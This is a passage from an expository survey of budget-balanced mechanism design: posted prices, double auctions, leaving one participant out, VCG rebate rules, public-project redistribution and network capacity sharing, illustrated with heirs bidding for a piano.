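| Market-like rule | 175 | 175 | less than 0.1% |

Before subtracting imbalances, the gain under the market-like rule is not statistically different from the gains under Kim's and Chen's rules. But under the market-like rule people rarely lose, and the organiser never has to cover a deficit or dispose of a surplus. Subjects also seem to have understood how to protect themselves, since they would have regretted fewer than 1 per cent of their proposals if the group had accepted them unchanged.

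Van Essen and Walker's subjects played an exact equilibrium in 26 per cent of rounds, while subjects in the earlier experiment never did. Van Essen and Walker warn against reading much into this comparison, because the market-like rule has a great many equilibria and each of the other rules has essentially one. Subjects in the earlier experiment could also choose requests to the nearest hundredth, which makes an exact match unlikely.

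In a newer experiment, Alberti and Mantilla applied the market-like rule to a project, such as a waste facility or a prison, that benefits two people but harms the third, who has to host it. The organiser has to get the beneficiaries to pay for the project and compensate the host. They conclude that asking for both prices and quantities may increase the provision of such projects, which supports the earlier result in a harder setting.

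## 1987 to 2026: Exact balance at the price of worse decisions

Groves payments keep every decision efficient but cannot balance the budget in general. Groves and Ledyard balanced it by giving up dominant strategies. An organiser can instead keep both dominant strategies and exact balance by accepting a worse decision in some cases.

### A price that nobody can influence

Suppose again that Ben owns the piano and Ana wants to buy it. The organiser announces a price of 500 euros, and they trade only if both agree. Neither can gain by lying, Ben receives exactly what Ana pays, and nobody is worse off than without a trade.

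Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, proved that for one buyer and one seller, posted prices are essentially the only rules with all these properties. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) gives a short argument. Honesty requires that a trader's own report not affect the price they face. Budget balance makes the buyer's and seller's prices equal, so the common price cannot depend on either report.

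If the price varies with the reported values, the payments may not balance. Suppose the organiser wants a price of 3 (in hundreds of euros) when the piano is worth 2 to Ben and 4 to Ana, and a price of 7 when it is worth 6 to Ben and 8 to Ana. If it is instead worth 2 to Ben and 8 to Ana, they must still trade, because honest reporting is always in their interest only if a higher value for Ana or a lower one for Ben never stops a trade. Ana's price depends only on Ben's report of 2, so she pays 3. Ben's depends only on Ana's report of 8, so he receives 7, which is 4 more than she pays.

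The organiser may draw the price at random before hearing any reports, but at least one of the possible prices, used alone, does at least as well on average. According to *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the 1987 proof covers deterministic rules and some families of randomised rules. Later work removed most of these restrictions.

If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 euros, the best price is 500. Ana and Ben then trade a quarter of the time and gain 500 euros on average when they do, so the rule gives them an average gain of 125 euros overall. Efficient trade would create 167, and the best balanced rule under Bayesian equilibrium creates 141. With a posted price, however, Ana and Ben need no beliefs about each other, and only the organiser needs some idea of their values to choose a good price.

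Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional bargaining and posted prices*, extended the result to deterministic bargaining over several goods and quantities. Kuzmics and Steg, in *On public good provision mechanisms with dominant strategies and balanced budget*, found a similar restriction for a yes-or-no public good, provided that people with the lowest possible value gain nothing from taking part. Each person then has a fixed threshold, and the group gets the good only if everyone's value is at least their threshold. Suppose three neighbours would each pay 4 euros towards a streetlight costing 12. If it is worth 6 to Ana, 5 to Ben and 3 to Carla, the light does not go up because Carla's value is below 4, even though the light is worth 14 in total.

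*Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) shows that a rule that lets the organiser keep a surplus can create more gains from trade than any posted price. The rule has to use chance. Suppose the piano is worth either 2 to Ben and 4 to Ana, or 6 to Ben and 8 to Ana. No single price suits both pairs of values, so under a lottery between posted prices their chances of trading add up to at most 1. If the organiser may keep a surplus, each pair can trade with probability 3/4. When they trade, Ana pays what the piano is worth to her, Ben receives what it is worth to him, and the organiser keeps the difference of 2. If the piano is worth 2 to Ben and 8 to Ana, they always trade. Ana pays 4 × 3/4 + 8 × 1/4 = 5 and Ben receives 6 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 5, so there is no deficit.

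In this example the organiser keeps all the gain from the extra trades, leaving none for the traders. Babaioff and colleagues obtained their unlimited improvements for the traders by chaining many such pairs.

### McAfee's double auction

With several buyers and sellers, the organiser can set the price using the bids and offers of people who do not trade. This is the idea behind McAfee (1992), *A dominant strategy double auction*.

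In the earlier bicycle market, three owners value their bicycles at 2, 4 and 6, and three buyers value a bicycle at 9, 7 and 5. Two trades are worthwhile. The organiser proposes a price of 5.50, the average of the values of the next owner and buyer in line, 6 and 5. The second owner and the second buyer both accept this price, so both trades go ahead. The payments balance exactly and the decision is efficient. Groves payments would have left a deficit of 2.

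Now suppose the third owner values her bicycle at 12. The average of 12 and 5 is 8.50, which is more than the 7 the second buyer would pay. The organiser then cancels the second trade and uses that pair's values as prices. The first buyer pays 7, the first owner receives 4, and 3 is left over. The second buyer could get a bicycle by claiming a value of 8.60, but she would then pay 8.50 for something worth 7 to her.

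McAfee's auction therefore never runs a deficit, and it leaves a surplus only when the organiser cancels a trade. The cancelled trade is the least valuable one, so if k trades are worthwhile, the loss is at most 1/k of the possible gain.

That figure counts the surplus as a gain, though the traders don't receive it. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, describe markets in which nearly all the gain becomes surplus. Suppose nine owners value their bicycles at 0 and a tenth owner values his at 1, while nine buyers value a bicycle at 100 and a tenth buyer values one at 99. The organiser cancels the trade between the tenth owner and the tenth buyer. The other nine buyers each pay 99, and the other nine owners each receive 1. These trades create a gain of 900, of which the traders keep 18.

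Segal-Halevi and colleagues balance the budget by using one price for everybody, the lower of the next owner's value and the value of the last buyer with a worthwhile trade. If the owners' values are 2, 4 and 6, the price is 6 and both trades go ahead. If the third owner's value is 12 instead, the price is 7, the second buyer drops out, and a lottery decides which of the two owners with the lowest values sells to the first buyer. The traders then gain 6 on average. Under McAfee's auction the total gain is 7, but the organiser keeps 3 and the traders get 4.

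The lottery is necessary because both owners would like to sell at 7. If the organiser always chose the owner with the lower value, the other would have a reason to understate hers. On average, the group still loses at most 1/k of the possible gain.

In a large market, even a price fixed in advance does well if the organiser knows how values are distributed. *Fixed Price Approximability of the Optimal Gain From Trade* (2017) calculates how likely such a price is to come close to the greatest possible gain when all buyers' values come from one distribution and all sellers' values come from the same or a different one. Its formula implies that with 1,000 expected trades, a fixed price has about a 98.7 per cent chance of achieving at least 90 per cent of that gain.

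### Leaving one person out

A posted price does not help the three heirs, since none of them owns the piano yet. Faltings (2005), in *A Budget-balanced, Incentive-compatible Scheme for Social Choice*, proposed ignoring one person's report. The others choose what is best for them as a group and make their usual pivot payments to the person left out.

| Heir left out | Who gets the piano | Ana pays | Ben pays | Carla pays | Value of the decision |
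|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Ana | 6 | 0 | −6 | 9 |
| Ben | Ana | 1 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| Ana | Ben | −1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The payments always sum to zero. Honesty is a dominant strategy, because the person left out cannot affect anything and the others bid in an ordinary Vickrey auction. If the organiser leaves out each heir with equal probability, the average value is (9 + 9 + 6)/3 = 8. Drawing lots for the piano would give an average of about 5.3, and a Vickrey auction whose payment left the family would give 3.

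The organiser must choose whom to leave out without looking at the reports. Always leaving out the lowest bidder would give the piano to the person who values it most, but Ben could then bid less than Carla and collect Ana's payment.

If values are never negative, choosing at random whom to exclude secures on average at least (n − 1)/n of the best possible total for n people. Guo, Naroditskiy and colleagues give a short proof in *Budget-Balanced and Nearly Efficient Randomized Mechanisms*. The people who remain choose what is best for them as a group, so together they get at least as much value as the efficient decision would give them. Each person remains in n − 1 of the n possible draws. For the heirs, this guarantees an average of at least 6 of the 9, and the average would be exactly 6 if the piano were worth nothing to Ben and Carla.

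The payments can be odd, since Carla receives 6 or nothing depending on the draw. Guo and colleagues also study a version in which people pay the average over all the draws, so Ana pays 2, Ben pays nothing and Carla receives 2. The budget still balances, but honesty is now best only when people don't yet know the draw. Ana owes 2 even if the draw gives the piano to Ben.

For a yes-or-no project with a known cost, they improve the guarantee to n/(n + 1), counting the money saved as value if the group doesn't build. With probability 1/(n + 1), the organiser builds without asking anyone. Otherwise the organiser ignores one person chosen at random and builds only if the others' values cover the whole cost.

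In *Budget Balance in Social Choice* (2006), Faltings proposed using the idea for airport slots. In the paper's example, four airlines value a slot at 10, 8, 3 and 1, and an airport has two slots. An ordinary auction raises 3 per slot. If the airport keeps the money, it can increase its revenue from 6 to 8 by closing a runway and selling only one slot. Leaving out a random airline and paying it the money instead removes this incentive. The airlines then get a total of 15 on average, compared with 12 when they pay the airport and the 18 they would get from the efficient allocation if they paid nothing.

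The ignored airline gets no slot, which would be a serious problem if the organiser ignored the same airline at every airport. Faltings therefore suggests ignoring different airlines in different parts of a large problem, and paying each airline only with money from decisions it cannot influence.

### Why somebody has to be left out

Nath and Sandholm assumed that each person's value for each option can lie anywhere within a range of width M. They proved that a deterministic rule must ignore at least one person's reported values if it balances the budget exactly, makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy and treats all options alike.

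Under these conditions, the organiser must choose the option with the highest weighted sum of values, with a fixed weight for each person. Suppose Ana and Ben both have positive weights, and a change in Ana's report switches the decision. To keep her honest, her payment must change in proportion to what Ben loses or gains from the switch. For the payments to balance, Ben's must change by the opposite amount. But Ben's payment cannot depend on the size of his own loss, or he would exaggerate it. If his loss were slightly different, Ana's payment would change but his would not, so the payments would no longer balance. At least one person must therefore have a weight of zero, and that person receives whatever the others pay.

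The theorem doesn't cover posted prices because they treat the options differently, allowing a trade only if both people agree to it. It doesn't directly cover the piano either, because it allows people to value every option differently, whereas Ana doesn't care whether Ben or Carla gets the piano if she doesn't.

The best rule of this kind ignores one person and weights everybody else equally. It can lose almost M in total, the most that one person's opinion can be worth, and no other rule guarantees a smaller loss. The worst total loss does not grow with the group, so the worst loss per person is M/n. If M is 10 euros, ten friends choosing a film lose at most 1 euro per person, and 100 friends lose at most 10 cents per person.

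Letting the organiser run a surplus or deficit doesn't help much. If values are unbounded, the combined loss per person from bad decisions and unbalanced payments still cannot fall faster than 1/n.

If there are only two options, choosing the ignored person at random roughly halves the worst expected loss. With two people, for example, the loss falls from M, when the organiser always ignores the same person, to M/2. Choosing at random doesn't reduce the worst expected loss if there are more options than people. Other ways of randomising may do better, but Nath and Sandholm's calculations show that, for two people and two options, no balanced rule with dominant strategies can get the worst expected loss below about M/5. They leave open whether any rule comes close to that.

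Real groups are unlikely to be as divided as in the worst case. Nath and Sandholm drew random groups of 10 to 210 people from databases of film and joke ratings and ignored one member at random. The average loss was about 5 times smaller than the worst-case figure in the smallest groups and almost 100 times smaller in the largest.

### What share of the value balanced trade can secure

Recent work has settled how much exact balance can reduce efficiency when one buyer and one seller have independent values and the organiser knows the distributions. The answer depends on whether efficiency is measured by total value, which includes what the object is worth to the seller, or only by the gains from trade.

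Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, proved that the best posted price always secures at least 73.8 per cent of the greatest possible total value. No other voluntary, exactly balanced rule with dominant strategies can guarantee more. Another team independently found the same figure. In the hardest cases, the buyer's value is usually ordinary but has a tiny chance of being enormous. A low price then shuts out sellers who value the object highly, while a high price shuts out buyers with ordinary values. If the seller has two units and both must trade at the same price, the guarantee falls below 72.91 per cent.

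Posted prices guarantee no fixed share of the gains from trade. Lin and colleagues calculated that the best price secures at least 54 per cent of the possible gains when those gains equal the object's value to the seller, 36 per cent when they are a tenth of that value, and 26 per cent when they are a hundredth. Babaioff and colleagues proved that no rule with dominant strategies guarantees a fixed share, even if the organiser may keep money and the money kept counts as a gain.

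Posted prices do better in ordinary cases. If the median buyer values the object more than the median seller does, a price based on the two medians achieves at least half of the gains from trade, according to a 2008 result by McAfee.

Liu and colleagues proved that under Bayesian equilibrium, where honesty need only be best on average, the best voluntary, balanced rule always secures at least 50 per cent of the possible gains, and that for some distributions it cannot secure noticeably more. Earlier results had only placed the guarantee between about 32 and 74 per cent. The stricter requirement that honesty be best whatever the other trader reports is therefore what rules out a guaranteed share of the gains.

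An organiser who knows the distributions would like the best rule for that case, but it may be hard to compute if the rule must be deterministic, have dominant strategies, balance exactly and leave no participant with a loss. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asks whether an algorithm can find the best such rule in polynomial time, even for two people.

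## 1997 to 2026: Returning the surplus without spoiling incentives

Posting a price or ignoring an heir at random balances the budget, but sometimes the piano doesn't go to the heir who values it most. An organiser who insists on an efficient decision and on honesty as a dominant strategy must use Groves payments, which generally cannot return all the money (unless people are unsure which payment rule applies). The organiser can still return part of it if no one's rebate depends on their own report. Moulin (2007), in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*, traces this idea to a 1979 paper by Laffont and Maskin.

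### Sharing out what the organiser is sure to collect

In *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (2006), Cavallo gives each person a rebate of 1/n of the revenue that the others' reports guarantee, no matter what that person reports. In the piano auction with bids of 9, 6 and 1, Ben's and Carla's bids guarantee revenue of 1, so Ana gets 1/3 back. Ana's and Carla's bids also guarantee 1, so Ben gets 1/3. Ana's and Ben's bids guarantee 6, so Carla gets 2.

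The guaranteed amount is never more than the actual revenue, so n rebates, each 1/n of a guaranteed amount, cannot cause a deficit. Here the rebates add up to 8/3, which leaves 10/3 of Ana's payment of 6 unreturned. The heirs keep a total of 5.67, compared with 3 if the whole payment left the family. Ignoring one heir at random gave them a total of 8 on average.

With bids v_1 ≥ v_2 ≥ v_3 and so on, the two highest bidders each get v_3/n and everyone else gets v_2/n. The unreturned amount is therefore

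2(v_2 − v_3)/n,

which is small if the group is large or the second and third bids are close. With bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the winner pays 8 and 6.50 comes back.

If only Ana and Ben inherit, the rule returns nothing, because either of them could have bid 0 and reduced the revenue to 0. No other voluntary rule that treats them alike can return more. Let f(x) be the rebate for an heir whose only rival bids x. If Ana bids x and Ben bids 0, the organiser collects nothing, so f(0) + f(x) cannot be more than 0. Neither rebate can be negative because participation is voluntary, so both are 0.

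Martin Bailey had proposed a similar rebate for public goods in 1997. Each person gets 1/n of what the organiser would have collected if that person had been absent. In an auction this equals Cavallo's rebate, but for a public project it can cause a deficit. Suppose a free streetlight is worth 5 to Ana, 5 to Ben and −3 to Carla. Nobody is pivotal, so nobody pays. But without Ana, Ben would be pivotal and would pay 3, so Ana is due a third of that, a rebate of 1. Ben is due 1 for the same reason, but no money has been collected to pay them.

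Cavallo's rule never has this problem, but it sometimes returns nothing at all. Suppose the three are choosing a colour for their staircase, and Ben would gain 5 from blue while Carla would gain 4 from green. If Ana also claimed to gain 5 from blue, blue would win by so much that nobody would be pivotal, and the revenue would be 0. Any positive rebate for Ana would cause a deficit in that case. Cavallo proves that when people may hold any values for the options, no efficient, voluntary rule with dominant strategies and no deficit can return anything. The piano is different because Ana cannot claim to gain when Ben gets it.

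Rebates are still possible when people bid for several goods. In one of Cavallo's examples, three people bid for two different goods, separately or as a bundle, and get back 9.67 of the 11 they pay.

The money left over has to go to somebody whose welfare does not matter to the group. Cavallo suggests that a group without a trusted organiser could run the scheme itself if its members could destroy money in public. The list of participants has to be fixed in advance, or people with no use for a piano would join to collect rebates.

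### The best rebates for identical objects

Cavallo's rule returns the most of any efficient, voluntary and deficit-free rule that treats everybody alike, if a rebate may depend only on the second-highest of the others' bids. Rules that also use the lower bids can return more, although Cavallo argued that none could. Guo and Vincent Conitzer found the best such rule for identical objects, and Moulin found it independently.

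Suppose four heirs bid v_1 ≥ v_2 ≥ v_3 ≥ v_4 for one piano, and the organiser collects v_2. Let each heir's rebate be

a × (highest other bid) + b × (second-highest other bid) + c × (third-highest other bid).

The number a must be 0. If only Ana bids more than 0, the organiser collects nothing. A positive a would then give the other three money the organiser does not have, and a negative a would charge them for taking part.

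The two highest bidders therefore each get b·v_3 + c·v_4, the third gets b·v_2 + c·v_4, and the fourth gets b·v_2 + c·v_3. The total is

2b·v_2 + (2b + c)·v_3 + 3c·v_4.

This must never exceed v_2, and it should always be at least k·v_2 for the largest possible share k. Because the total is linear in the ordered bids, its extremes occur when v_3 and v_4 each equal either 0 or v_2. Three conditions are therefore enough to cover every possible set of bids:

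- k ≤ 2b ≤ 1, when v_3 and v_4 are both 0
- k ≤ 4b + c ≤ 1, when v_3 equals v_2 and v_4 is 0
- k ≤ 4b + 4c ≤ 1, when v_3 and v_4 both equal v_2

The best solution is b = 2/7 and c = −1/7, which guarantees a share of k = 4/7. A larger k would require b above 2/7. By the second condition, c is at most 1 − 4b, so 4b + 4c would be at most 4 − 12b, which is less than 4/7 and breaks the third condition.

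The argument uses only cases in which each heir bids either 0 or one common amount, so Guo and Conitzer could extend it to rebates that are not linear in the bids and show that none guarantees a larger share. For three heirs, Cavallo's rule is the best.

Suppose a cousin, Dora, joins the three heirs and values the piano at 0. The new rule returns 3.86 of Ana's 6, and Cavallo's returns 3.50. If Carla and Dora both valued the piano at 6, Cavallo's rule would return all 6 and the new one only 3.43. The new rule returns less in the easy cases so that it can return more in the hardest one.

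| Number of heirs | Largest unreturned share, Cavallo's rule | Largest unreturned share, best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 50% | 42.9% |
| 5 | 40% | 26.7% |
| 6 | 33.3% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 25% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.004% |

For one object and n heirs, the rule with the best worst-case guarantee leaves at most (n − 1)/(2^(n−1) − 1) of the surplus unreturned, a bound that roughly halves with each additional heir. In small groups, however, Cavallo's rule returns more on average. If values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, Cavallo's rule leaves an average of 1.00 unreturned with four heirs, while the best worst-case rule leaves 1.71. The best worst-case rule returns more on average only with eight or more heirs.

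An organiser who can tolerate deficits can come closer to balance. With three heirs, each heir's rebate would be half, instead of a third, of the lower of the other two bids. The surplus or deficit would then be at most half of the revenue, whereas the best rule without deficits may leave two thirds of it unreturned.

The same guarantees hold if people want several identical objects, provided each additional one is worth no more to them than the one before. If a second object can be worth more than the first, as with the shoes in a pair, no rule can guarantee to return any of the surplus. Guo's *Worst-Case Optimal Redistribution of VCG Payments in Heterogeneous-Item Auctions with Unit Demand* (2012) covers objects that differ, when each person wants only one.

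### Measuring the loss against value instead of revenue

Guo and Conitzer measure a rule by the share of the revenue it returns. Moulin compares the lost money with the total value of the efficient decision, because the revenue may be a tiny fraction of that value. If the piano is worth 900 to Ana, 1 to Ben and nothing to Carla, the revenue is 1, so losing all of it costs the family only about 0.1 per cent of the value.

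For a single object, both measures lead to the same rule and the same percentages, because the two highest bids are equal in the worst case. The rules can differ when there are several objects and the organiser is allowed to leave some people worse off for taking part.

Suppose three people bid for two identical bicycles, and each values a bicycle at 5. In a Vickrey auction, the two winners pay 5 each, so the payments consume the entire value of 10. Moulin shows that no voluntary rule does better in the worst case when there is one fewer object than people.

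If people can't refuse to take part, each person can get 3/5 of the lower of the other two bids, minus 1/5 of the higher. This returns 6 of the 10, and the group never loses more than 40 per cent of the value. But if a bicycle is worth 9 to Ana and nothing to Ben and Carla, Ben and Carla must pay 1.80 each. Guo and Conitzer's measure rules this out, because the auction raises no revenue in that case, yet the group loses 3.60.

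Moulin (2009), in *Almost budget-balanced VCG mechanisms to assign multiple objects*, reports that participation is voluntary under the best rule for one object but not for two or more. The difference matters most when objects are plentiful. If there are enough objects for a fixed share of the people, and that share is below half, the worst loss shrinks exponentially as the group grows, whether or not participation is voluntary. If there are enough for three quarters of the people, every voluntary rule loses at least two thirds of the total value in some case, however large the group. Compulsory rules do worst when there are enough objects for half of the people, but the loss then still falls roughly as 0.8/√n, where n is the number of people. With 100 people and 50 objects, it is about 8 per cent.

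An organiser who accepts slightly inefficient decisions can do better than that. In an example Moulin credits to Jason Hartline, the organiser gives one of the 50 bicycles to a person chosen without looking at the reports and sells the other 49 in a Vickrey auction. The same person receives all the auction payments, so the budget balances exactly, as it did when the organiser left out one heir. Nobody is worse off for taking part. The only possible inefficiency is that the first bicycle goes to somebody with no use for it, which loses at most 1/50 of the total value.

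### Rebates for a public project

Good rebates are much harder to find for a yes-or-no project than for an auction, because the project's decision and payments depend on the total of everybody's values, while an auction's pivot payments depend on a single bid.

Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues, in *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems* (2012), treat the cost of the project as money that the group already has. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have each put 4 euros into a pot for a streetlight that costs 12, and each gets 4 back if they don't build it. If the light is worth 12 to Ana and nothing to the others, its total value just reaches the cost, so they build it. Ben and Carla each lose the 4 euros they would have got back, so Ana's pivot payment is 8. Subtracting that payment from the light's value of 12 leaves the group with 4, a third of what the pot was worth.

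In general, pivot payments guarantee a group of n only 1/n of the best possible total. Cavallo's rebates do not help, because anyone could always have reduced the revenue to zero by changing their claim. Ana, for example, could do so by claiming 12 if the other two value the light at 8 or more in total, and by claiming 0 otherwise.

No efficient rule with dominant strategies and no deficit can guarantee three neighbours more than 2/3 of the best possible total, S, which is the larger of 12 and the sum of their values. This follows from the four cases in which zero, one, two or three neighbours value the light at 12 and the rest value it at 0. The total payment is the sum of the Groves terms h_i minus 2S. To avoid a deficit and leave the group with at least a share r of S, the sum of the terms must lie between 2S and (3 − r)S.

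Write h_0, h_1 and h_2 for a person's term when none, one or both of the other two report 12.

- If nobody wants the light, S is 12, so 3h_0 is at least 24 and h_0 is at least 8.
- If one neighbour wants it, S is 12, so h_0 + 2h_1 is at most 36 − 12r. Therefore 2h_1 is at most 28 − 12r.
- If two want it, S is 24, so 2h_1 + h_2 is at least 48. Therefore h_2 is at least 20 + 12r.
- If all three want it, S is 36, so 3h_2 is at most 108 − 36r. Therefore h_2 is at most 36 − 12r.

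The last two conditions are compatible only if 20 + 12r ≤ 36 − 12r, so r is at most 2/3.

Naroditskiy and colleagues found a rule that reaches 2/3 for three people. Its terms change slope when the total value to the other two people passes half the cost or the full cost, and when the higher of their two values passes half the cost. When only Ana wants the light, the rule leaves Ben and Carla with 2 euros each instead of nothing. Like the auction rule, it does worse in easier cases. If the light is worth 6, 5 and 4 euros to the three neighbours, nobody is pivotal, so pivot payments waste nothing, but this rule wastes 2 euros.

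For larger groups, Naroditskiy and colleagues calculated upper bounds from a similarly short list of cases. The bound is 2/3 for four people and 5/7 for five, and it approaches 1 as the group grows. Adding many more cases never lowered the bounds, so they conjectured that for every group size, some rule achieves the bound. If so, the loss would become negligible in large groups.

They could not find such rules, but they proposed a method that later work built on. Each person's rebate is based on an estimate of the total pivot payments that treats their own value as a random draw from the others' values. Everyone then pays a charge to cover the largest deficit that could result. The method guarantees about 35 per cent of the best total for four people and 39 per cent for six, compared with 25 and 17 per cent under pivot payments.

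### Estimating the shortfall, then the error

Until 2026, the best proven guarantee for large groups was (n + 1)/(2n), or slightly more than half, which Guo published in 2019. A second rule that Guo published that year had a guarantee that approached 1, but only if all values were fractions whose denominators stayed below a fixed limit. This condition is restrictive even though prices come in whole cents, because in the difficult cases it means that nearly everybody in a large group reports exactly 0. If everyone instead values the project at 1/n of its cost, the rule collects nearly three times the best possible total.

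*Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, October 2026) removed the requirement that values have bounded precision. The new rule is efficient, has dominant strategies and never runs a deficit, and its guarantee approaches 1 for values of any kind.

The shortfall is the amount by which the cost exceeds the total value, or 0 if it doesn't. The best possible total S is the sum of everybody's values plus the shortfall. If person i's Groves term were the sum of the others' values plus (n − 1)/n times the shortfall, the payments would balance exactly. The organiser can't use this term because the shortfall depends on i's own report, but can estimate the shortfall from the others' reports.

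Suppose the streetlight costs 12 and is worth 6 to Ana, 3 to Ben and 1 to Carla, so the total value falls short of the cost by 2. Ana's term uses only the others' values, 3 and 1. Filling in each of these for her missing report gives shortfalls of 5 and 7, which average 6. The same method gives 2 for Ben's term and 0 for Carla's. The three estimates average 2.67, which is 0.67 above the actual shortfall.

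This error depends on the total in a known way, so the organiser can estimate it too. For each person, the organiser calculates how far off the same filling-in method would be at each possible total, averages the result over the filled-in reports, and corrects the first estimate. In the example, the three estimates become 6, 1.375 and −0.375. They average 2.33, which halves the error to 0.33. The surplus is n − 1 times the error, so it falls from 1.33 euros to 0.67. The organiser can then repeat the correction on the error that remains.

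Guo proves that after m rounds the average error is at most 1/H_m times the average value, where

H_m = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

The proof expresses the shortfall as a combination of cosine waves. Each round multiplies the error in every wave by a fixed number between 0 and 1, and a theorem from complex analysis then limits the sum of the remaining errors. H_m grows without limit, so the error vanishes as the number of rounds increases, but slowly. The bound is about 1/2 after four rounds and does not fall below 1/4 until the 31st.

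This bound applies to a simplified version in which the random draw may include the person's own report. Since the real rule can draw only from the others' reports, the error may be larger by up to 4m·2^m/n times the average value. Extra rounds therefore help only if the group is very large, and Guo sets m at about half the base-2 logarithm of n. Finally, everyone pays a small charge, calculated from the others' reports, that covers the largest possible deficit. The charge at most doubles the loss. The rule therefore guarantees at least

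1 − 2(1/H_m + 4m·2^m/n)

of the best possible total. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/log log n.

The result answers a question that had been open since 2012, but it has little practical value. Even with the best choice of m, the formula gives no guarantee for groups of fewer than about 10,000 people, and it exceeds the 2019 guarantee of one half only for groups of more than 100 trillion. The rule may perform better than the formula suggests, and Guo does not claim that the rate is the best possible. The payments are also slow to calculate exactly. The organiser can estimate them quickly from random draws without affecting honesty, but deficits are then ruled out only on average.

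### Searching for rebate rules by computer

For small groups, the best results have come from computer searches. Guo recounts that Manisha, Jawahar and Gujar trained neural networks to set auction rebates in 2018, and that Wang, Zuo and Guo did the same for public projects in 2021. Such a network computes each person's payment from the others' reports, so honesty remains a dominant strategy whatever the network has learned.

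A rule's worst case is hard to find. The 2021 team estimated it by random sampling, which can be very misleading. Naroditskiy and colleagues had drawn a million random groups of ten people and calculated how pivot payments performed in each. The worst result was 82.7 per cent of the best possible total, but the true worst case is 10 per cent. That case requires one person who values the project at its whole cost and nine who don't want it at all, a combination that random draws almost never produce.

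In 2024 Guo combined neural networks with mixed integer programming, an optimisation method that can find the exact worst case, and showed that the earlier sampled figures were much too favourable. Guo also found optimal rules for groups of up to five people, which reach the bounds that Naroditskiy and colleagues conjectured. Nobody yet knows whether the bounds can be reached for six or more people.

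Rebate rules represented by neural networks are hard for people to understand. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) instead had a language model write rebate rules as short programs. The search scored each program, showed the model some earlier attempts, and asked it for a new one. The test case had four bidders and two identical objects, with values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

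The model's programs could produce rebates totalling more than the auction raised, so Liu and colleagues added a correction. An equal cut to every rebate, with none going below zero, would remove the deficit, but the size of that cut could depend on a person's own bid. The organiser instead reduces each person's rebate by the largest cut that any bid of theirs could have caused. This keeps honest bidding a dominant strategy and rules out deficits, but it returns less money.

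Average revenue in this setting is 0.80. The search measured how much of it each rule returned, averaged over 3,000 random sets of bids.

| Rule | Average amount returned |
|---|---|
| Cavallo's rule | 0.49 |
| Language model | 0.58 |
| Language model imitating a neural network | 0.59 |
| Neural network | 0.63 |

In the search that imitated a neural network, the model arrived at Cavallo's rule after 65 rounds and later found rules that do better, but only on average and for values spread evenly over a known range. With four bidders and two objects, no rule can guarantee to return more than a quarter of the revenue, and Cavallo's rule already guarantees that much.

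Language models also contributed to the 2026 proof. Guo posed the problem and stated the theorem to prove. Claude Fable 5.1 did not find a proof. GPT-6 Astra came up with the method of repeatedly estimating the error and produced a first proof, but people could not read it. Guo then directed more than twenty rewrites and checked every line.

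## 1998 to 2026: Dividing network capacity and other fixed resources

### Why engineers took up the problem

Rebates for a yes-or-no project need only one number from each person. On a network link, Groves payments would require every user to send a whole valuation curve, and to keep sending it as others join and leave, so engineers looked for rules with short messages.

A link also cannot carry more than its capacity, even for a moment, so if users find the equilibrium by playing repeatedly, their shares must fit in every round. Under some of the tax rules for public goods, early messages could lead to an impossible outcome, such as a flower bed of −5 square metres. Sinha and Anastasopoulos consider feasible shares in every round more important than a balanced budget in every round.

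Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla, Dora and Emil share a link with a capacity of 10 units. A share of x units is worth a·ln x euros, where a is 1 for Ana, 2 for Ben, 3 for Carla, 4 for Dora and 10 for Emil. (Some shares have a negative value, but only differences in value matter.) A small increase in a share is worth about a/x euros per unit. The efficient shares are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5, because a small increase is then worth about 2 euros per unit to each of them.

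### One number from each user

Frank Kelly and co-workers studied a rule under which each user sends a payment and receives capacity in proportion to it. The price per unit is the total payment divided by the capacity. If the five users take this price as given, they pay 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 euros. The price is then 2 euros, and the shares are efficient.

This assumption is reasonable while the software that sends data comes with the operating system and few people alter it. A strategic user, however, would notice that paying more raises the price. In the Nash equilibrium, the price falls to about 1.41 and Emil gets 4.14 units instead of 5, so the group loses about 0.32 euros of value. Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved that such equilibria always achieve at least 75 per cent of the best possible total value. Yang and Hajek (2006), in *Revenue and Stability of a Mechanism for Efficient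 Allocation*, report a result by Johari that, under some regularity conditions, no rule guarantees more if each user sends a single number and everyone faces the same price.

Users can also manipulate a price that a computer finds step by step. *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort, 2013) gives an example in which two users divide one unit, and a user with a share of z bears a cost of (1 − z)². The computer announces a price, the users reply with the amounts they want, and the computer adjusts the price until demand equals supply. If both users reply honestly, each gets half a unit at a price of 1 and bears a total cost of 0.75, including the payment. If one user always asks for a third of a unit, the price settles at 2/3 and that user's total cost falls to 0.67.

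Tanaka and colleagues proved that even a procedure with many rounds must use Groves payments if it always ends in an efficient decision and each person does best to follow it when the others do, whatever their private costs. The result assumes that those costs can be any quadratic functions. A long exchange of messages therefore does not by itself avoid the difficulty of balancing Groves payments.

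Yang and Hajek kept the messages short by weakening the equilibrium requirement. Each user sends a number b_i and receives the fraction b_i/B of the capacity, where B is the sum of the numbers. In one of their rules, the user pays

(B − b_i)·ln(B/(B − b_i)).

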